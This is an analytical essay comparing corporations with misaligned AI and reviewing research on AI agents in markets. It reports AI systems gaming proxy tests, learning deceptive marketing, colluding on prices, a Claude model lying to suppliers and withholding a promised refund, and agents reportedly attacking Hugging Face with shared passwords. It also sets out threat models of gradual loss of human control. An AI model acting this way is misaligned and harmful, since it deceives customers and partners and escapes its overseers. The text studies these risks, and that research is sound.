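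LaCroix and Bengio use the comparison between firms and AI to improve the law, while other writers use it to argue that the machine people fear already exists. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, Tim Maly's 2013 post on the blog Quiet Babylon, starts with a story about an AI that is rewarded when people press a button. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and press the button itself. Maly suggests that the pursuit of profit similarly stayed close to what benefits people for a long time, while new products were the best way to make money, and that firms later found they could reshape the world to suit themselves. He describes his thoughts as hasty and in need of about a million caveats.

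In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations paperclip maximisers, after Bostrom's example. *Maximizing paper clips* (Loukides, 2019) discusses this alongside the publisher Tim O'Reilly's argument that the real danger comes when automated financial systems work properly, because they maximise short-term shareholder value and nothing else. Also in 2017, the short-story writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence as unrestrained capitalism. He wrote that a machine that would destroy civilisation to grow more strawberries lacks insight, as do companies that pursue growth regardless of the consequences.

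The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 that many people worried about AI are academics with no connection to Silicon Valley business. He also objected that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. The second objection is right, since even if executives did see their own companies in the paperclip maker, a real paperclip maker could still be dangerous.

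Yudkowsky's reply, in the Arbital page *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, is about capability. He argues that corporations have few of the properties that would make a single mistake in an AI's objective fatal to everyone. Putting many people together doesn't produce one much more intelligent mind. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against world champion Garry Kasparov, with strong young players advising them. They played well but lost. A company can do things that no individual could, such as building an airliner, but mostly by dividing the work into parts that individuals can do.

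The analogy is closest on objectives and much weaker on the other points.

| Feature | Large firm | AI in the argument for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Profit, mixed with managers' aims and legal duties; owners can change it | One fixed objective that it protects |
| Speed | Major decisions take weeks or years | Could plan and act much faster than people |
| Copying | Must hire and train each new employee | Could copy its skills wherever it has computers |
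| Self-improvement | Can reorganise and buy better tools, but relies on human minds | Could redesign itself or build a better successor |
| Staff | People with their own values, who can refuse, resign or go to the press | Possibly copies that share its objective |
| Customers | Fails if people stop buying | Needs people only until it can replace them |
| Law | Has assets that courts can seize and managers they can imprison | Might operate where no court can reach it |

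Human staff affect several other rows. A firm can't move much faster than the people who approve its plans, and it can't keep a harmful plan secret without their cooperation. Staff are an unreliable safeguard, because they obey orders and bonuses can align them with profit. Still, each harmful plan has to pass through many people who have families and neighbours outside the firm. A firm run mostly by AI would more closely resemble a misaligned AI.

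The entries for AI describe a hypothetical system. Current models don't clearly fit all of them, and they fit the first least clearly. Firms also vary. The small survey in which more intelligent organisations were rated as less coherent is consistent with Cyert and March's picture of firms as coalitions.

### Existence, survival and remedies

The comparison works best as proof that misaligned optimisers can exist. Tobacco companies are a clear example. In 2006, an American federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, and had sold "light" cigarettes to people worried about their health while knowing that these were probably no safer. The companies found new ways to protect sales when old ones stopped working, and the harm grew with their success, though no single person needed to want people to die.

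The example of a tobacco company shows that a capable organisation can pursue a harmful proxy, but it doesn't establish much about AI. The company gets its aims from owners and managers who want money, while an AI gets whatever aims its training produces. The example isn't evidence that training will produce an AI with such a proxy, or that the AI could escape control.

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, an internet forum post, uses the comparison as evidence that people can survive such optimisers. It argues that markets are superintelligent, because they produce far more than unorganised people could, and that they improve themselves exponentially, are hard to align and are hard to understand. The post concludes that these four properties can't be enough to make something an existential risk, because people have lived with markets for centuries.

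If something had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance of surviving 300 years would be about 5%, so survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. With a 0.1% annual chance, the figure would be 74%, so survival is only weak evidence against it. The record of firms and markets applies to AI only if whatever has limited their harm would also limit the harm done by AI. The forum post counts anything more productive than unorganised people as superintelligent, a definition that ignores the most important difference between firms and AI.

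Firms that escaped the usual limits are less reassuring examples. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, where most of its subjects could not take their business elsewhere. When famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting taxes while perhaps several million people died. Humanity survived the company largely because the British state was stronger and eventually took over its territories. If an AI became stronger than every government, nobody could take control away from it in this way.

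Loukides makes the boldest claim about remedies, that if people bring today's firms and financial systems under control, they will inevitably develop the tools to manage future AI. He thinks worrying about hypothetical machines distracts from this work. Some lessons from firms do carry over to AI. LaCroix and Bengio discuss work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who compare an AI's reward function to an employment contract. No contract can cover every situation, because nobody can foresee them all or afford to write them all down. Contracts still work because courts, customs and shared expectations fill the gaps. An AI would likewise need some way to learn what the people around it consider wrong, including things its reward function leaves out.

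But "inevitably" is too strong. Most controls on firms depend on limits that an AI might not share. Fines work because firms need money, prison sentences deter managers because they value their freedom, and whistleblowing requires an insider who objects. Establishing that the tobacco companies were lying also took decades, and such slow correction was possible only because the companies couldn't stop it. Controls on firms are more directly useful while firms are building AI. If a developer has to pay for the damage its system does, safety testing becomes part of pursuing profit, though the developer couldn't fully pay for a disaster whose damage exceeded its assets.

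## AI agents inside firms and markets

Firms increasingly give part of their work to AI agents, so one imperfect optimiser now acts inside another. A firm's owners mostly want profit, while the agent pursues whatever its training and instructions have led it to pursue. Market prices affect how much this difference costs the firm, and competition may affect which agents firms keep using.

### An agent that divides its effort

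Pinter (2026) asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* whether prices would restrain an agent with a misspecified objective. The paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements but does not represent the bank's views.

Each firm has a fixed amount of computing capacity. Its agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task that nobody authorised, such as passing software tests without writing software that works. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

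*m* × profit(*a*) + ψ × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

The second term is the agent's proxy score. The weight ψ measures how much the agent values that score, and the offset *b*₀ affects how quickly extra diversion becomes less rewarding. The factor *m* is the share of profit the firm expects to keep, given the chance of a disaster that hits every firm at once.

If the agent diverts anything, it does so until the last unit adds as much to its proxy score as it costs in expected profit:

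*m* × marginal profit = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*)

Suppose ψ is 10 and *b*₀ is 1. If the expected marginal profit on the left is 2, the agent diverts 4 units, because 10/(1 + 4) = 2. If expected marginal profit rises to 2.5, the agent diverts 3 units, and if it falls to 1.25, the agent diverts 7. If it is at least 10 even when the agent diverts nothing, the agent does only useful work despite its misspecified objective.

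As diversion spreads, firms have less useful computing and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the next unit of useful computing more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline. It limits the damage, but output, wages and total profit are still lower than they would be without diversion.

It also works only because the agent values profit. An agent that valued only its proxy score would divert all its capacity, regardless of wages.

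### How shared risk weakens the discipline

Diversion also makes the disaster more likely. Its probability is

*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*)

where *X* is total diversion and ξ is how sensitive the risk is to it. If the disaster leaves a fraction ρ of output, then *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*. The disaster reduces the firm's profit but not the agent's proxy score, because the agent has already passed its test. More diversion therefore makes useful work less rewarding, which leads to more diversion. In the example above, if marginal profit is 2.5 but firms expect to lose half of it, the expected figure is 1.25, and diversion is 7 units instead of 3.

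This feedback can produce several equilibria. In one of Pinter's examples, the disaster destroys 99% of output, and agents' expectations can be correct at three levels of diversion: about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. If agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep most of their profit, so they divert little. If they expect a lot, they see little to gain from useful work and divert a lot themselves. The middle level is unstable because a small error in expectations grows if agents keep updating them.

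Under the formula, the chance of disaster is about 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest. Agents with the same objective could therefore produce either economy, and even the better one is dangerous. A small change in the objective can also have a large effect. In this example, the low-diversion equilibrium disappears when ψ rises above about 0.0272, leaving only the high-diversion one.

### How much capacity firms install

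When owners choose how much capacity to buy, they expect their own agents to divert some of it but take wages and the risk of disaster as given. If all firms expand, wages rise, which weakens price discipline, and the extra diversion makes disaster more likely. In Pinter's one-industry example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, although about 0.86 would be best for people.

With two industries, firms can also install too little capacity. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and customers need both. Extra capacity in device-making leads to more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The higher price gives the software agents a reason to return to useful work.

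In a numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the first industry and 0.25% in the second, and slightly expanding the second reduces total diversion. Pinter tried 27 combinations of proxy weights. A small expansion of the second industry improved welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14.

This makes regulation harder. In the original example, a small charge on capacity in the first industry raises welfare, but a charge on the second lowers it. The same charge on both industries still raises welfare somewhat. Owners could also pay to check their agents' work. More checking alone may not help, because it increases useful work and so bids up wages. However, moving a little money from capacity to checking does help in the one-industry model.

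To gauge realistic sizes, Pinter asked four language models to estimate the parameters for 10,000 hypothetical software firms over a year. Under their 12 central answers, agents in Pinter's model would divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster. Each set of answers gives only one equilibrium.

These figures are in effect language models' guesses about how systems like themselves would behave, not measurements. The low diversion is largely an input, because most of the models directly estimated what agents would divert without shared risk. One model's ranges include a more pessimistic combination of values that produces three equilibria, although no model proposed that combination.

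### When selection acts on the objective

Pinter holds the agent's objective fixed. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, instead let competition change what machines pursue. Their machines copy themselves, including their software, and then use any remaining output to make goods for people. The efficient machine makes exactly one copy, which replaces it. If a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.05 copies, buyers who can't tell the two types apart give both the same amount of electricity. If prices and electricity use stay constant, the ratio of faulty to efficient machines grows about 130-fold over 100 generations.

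If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can prevent this. When a machine makes too many copies, they sell for nothing, so its owner has no reason to supply it with electricity. But Ely and Szentes prove that any imperfection in what buyers observe, however small, makes the efficient economy unstable. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only more machines, and people consume nothing.

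The reason is that as errors get smaller, buyers' ability to penalise them shrinks faster than the advantage they bring. Suppose a machine that makes ε extra copies has an advantage of ε and suffers a penalty of 100 × ε². If ε is 0.1, the penalty is 1, ten times the advantage, and the machine dies out. If ε is 0.001, the penalty is only a tenth of the advantage, and the machine spreads. Making detection 100 times more effective would stop this machine, but not one with an ε of 0.00001.

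No machine in this model has to plan, deceive anyone or want to survive. But the proof doesn't show that the collapse would be quick. A type of machine with an advantage of 0.00001 would take about 70,000 generations to double its numbers relative to the others. The model also assumes that machines install their own software on new hardware and that people can't change it, whereas developers now usually choose which AI runs on new computers.

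An earlier dispute was about who does the selecting. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will tend to favour selfish AI. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selecting AI is more like domesticating animals, because intelligent people choose the traits and may well choose docility. They accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Their reply is a good one for traits that buyers can see. Ely and Szentes's result matters most for traits that buyers can't see, because buyers can't avoid a fault they don't notice.

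### Farms that police each other

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep each other serving people. In his model, some farms grow barley and others grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each farm gives part of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion, so a farm that gives away half expands half as fast as an equally productive farm that gives none away.

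Farms can respond by refusing to trade with selfish partners. This rule isn't enough, because a farm that shares but trades with anyone does at least as well as one that enforces the rule. Once enough farms stop enforcing it, selfish farms can spread. Under a stricter rule, farms also refuse to trade with partners who don't enforce the rule. Chassang proves that a large population of farms following this stricter rule can drive out a few selfish ones.

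But it takes fewer mutants to displace strict farms than to displace selfish ones. If strict farms share half their beer and refuse all trade with selfish farms, they grow more slowly than selfish farms once the selfish farms exceed a third of the population. Repeated mutations will eventually push a finite population past that point. With ten farms and very rare mutations, the population would be in the strict state only about 0.2% of the time in the long run. Chassang therefore proposes a "pragmatic" rule, under which farms share and refuse trade only when enough others do the same.

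He tested these rules with 100 simulated farms run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna over 100 rounds, with ten runs for each set of starting rules. Each farm could read its partner's written principles before deciding whether to trade.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
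| Also refuse partners who aren't selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Sharing declined under all four sets of rules. In the last 20 rounds, farms that began with any of the first three sets sent people only about 6% of their beer on average. The stricter rule raised the percentage of beer that went to people but barely increased the amount, because farms refused so much trade that they made less beer.

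The decline came from changes to the farms' principles and from competition for new farms, not from the original instructions, which favoured people. In each round, every farm had up to a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch, and 40 farms passed to owners in proportion to their investment in expansion. The comparisons don't separate the effects of rewriting and competition. Chassang also set both rates high to save money, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about real businesses.

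He compares the model to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as reports on the attack show, the agents spread ideas rather than full copies of themselves. They shared discoveries, passwords and plans on a message board, and later agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how their task was scored. But at least one agent judged the activity unethical and declined to join in.

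### Losing control without a rogue maximiser

People might also lose control of their institutions even if no single AI is a dangerous maximiser. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than other goals. For example, a police force can more easily use it to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

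At first such measures are good guides, and people benefit. As the systems improve, they find more ways to score better on a measure without achieving what it stands for, such as by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People can add new measures, but those are proxies too, and the institutions that should correct the problem increasingly depend on similar systems. There may be no clear moment when people lose control. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a similar process in a single robot, but here it happens across a whole society. This path doesn't require dangerous agents, but Christiano also describes a second one that does, in which training produces systems that seek influence.

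AI researcher Andrew Critch sees the danger in competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies replacing their managers with AI because it is faster and cheaper. These companies increasingly trade with each other, and their human directors can no longer follow what the companies are doing. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Any company that refuses to automate loses its customers to the others. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it leads to much the same result whoever fills each role.

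Christiano replied that this story depends on AI managers failing the people they work for. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, so a manager that served them would warn them and help prevent it. This argument is persuasive when owners suffer most of the harm and can stop it. It is weaker for externalities, because an owner may get all the profit from her company's extra production but bear only a tiny part of the damage to the air. A loyal AI might advise her to keep producing and to support a law that restrains everyone. Whether that law passes would depend on politics as well as on AI systems' goals.

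*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence. If AI does the work more cheaply, people can no longer gain much by striking or refusing to serve. Losing influence in one area can then lead to losing it in another. Companies that don't need workers may lobby for rules that suit them, and a government funded by taxes on those companies has less reason to resist.

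Competitive markets weight people's wants by their budgets, and most people's budgets come from wages. So if AI drives wages towards zero, the economy will produce less for anyone without other income, even if markets work exactly as before.

People could keep their spending power by owning shares or receiving money from taxes on AI companies. That would answer the economic argument as long as governments protected those claims, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would stay responsive. Some oil-rich states that don't rely on taxing their citizens are indeed unresponsive to them. Norway is a counterexample, although it was already a democracy when it found oil. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, which suggests that institutions also serve people whose labour they don't need. But pensioners can vote, and many have working relatives.

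Christiano gives a more general reply in another essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). People with equally capable AI on their side could use any strategy that an uncontrolled AI could use to gain influence, so they could keep their share of it. Christiano lists several ways this could fail, one of which is that AI that serves people might be less competitive. Chassang's farms are a simple example, because beer sent to people can't pay for expansion. The reply is strong if serving people makes an AI only slightly less competitive, but if the disadvantage is large, people would need to tax or restrain the AIs that don't serve them.

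### Competition between developers

Competition may also affect how carefully companies develop AI. The economist James Miller usually defends free markets, but in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* he argues that they may be steering people towards an uncontrollable superintelligence. He compares the risk to a kind of pollution that neither bargaining nor regulation handles well, because the harm is global and delayed and people disagree about whether it exists. But the benefits of AI are immediate and could be worth trillions of dollars.

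Suppose two companies can each race to develop AI. Racing earns a company £4 billion but creates a risk that costs each of the two companies £3 billion on average. If only one company races, it gains £1 billion and the other loses £3 billion. If both race, each loses £2 billion. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

If the added risk cost each of them £5 billion, neither would race. Whether companies race therefore depends on how much of the harm falls on the company that causes it, as well as on competition. Miller argues that an employee who resigns changes little, because the company will hire someone almost as good. One commenter objects that the head of an AI company controls its resources, and has good reason to slow down if he expects a superintelligence to kill him. He may still continue if he thinks a rival will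 build it anyway, since his caution would then achieve little.

Miller suggests letting AI companies collude to slow development, although he accepts that they could become too powerful. Another commenter points out that each company would have a strong incentive to break the agreement, and that governments have failed to agree to eliminate nuclear weapons. The argument also rests on the assumption that a superintelligence would be dangerous, so it explains why companies might build one despite the danger but isn't evidence of the danger.

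### Experiments with AI sellers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when language models learn to win over an audience. Two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers, and the researchers trained the two small models on its choices and comments.

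In the main results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so even after the largest one, false posts could still be a small share of the total.

The harm increased even when the researchers told the models to be truthful, so the instructions didn't cause it. The most likely cause is the training signal, which rewarded approval from an audience that couldn't always detect a lie. Competition may not have been necessary, since a monopolist trained to persuade the same customers might have learned the same behaviour.

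Pricing experiments show another problem: sellers may compete too little. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in simulated markets. The programs learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cut its price. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar behaviour in GPT-4. Two copies of the model set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices stayed above the competitive level with both prompts tested, but were lower when the prompt pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The agents may have served their owners well while customers paid more.

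Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has AI models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. The model also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it, and lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

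The prompt had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which invited ruthless behaviour, but the model chose which lies to tell. Competition can explain the price-fixing but not the unpaid refund, because not paying it would have saved money even without a rival. The model also showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation, so it might treat real customers better.

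An earlier Claude model had the opposite problem in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs let it run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. The model, the instructions and the setting all differed between the two tests, so we can't tell which of these made the later model more ruthless. A better test would use the same model and the same business, with and without rivals. In half of the runs, "whatever it takes" would be replaced with an instruction to make a profit honestly.
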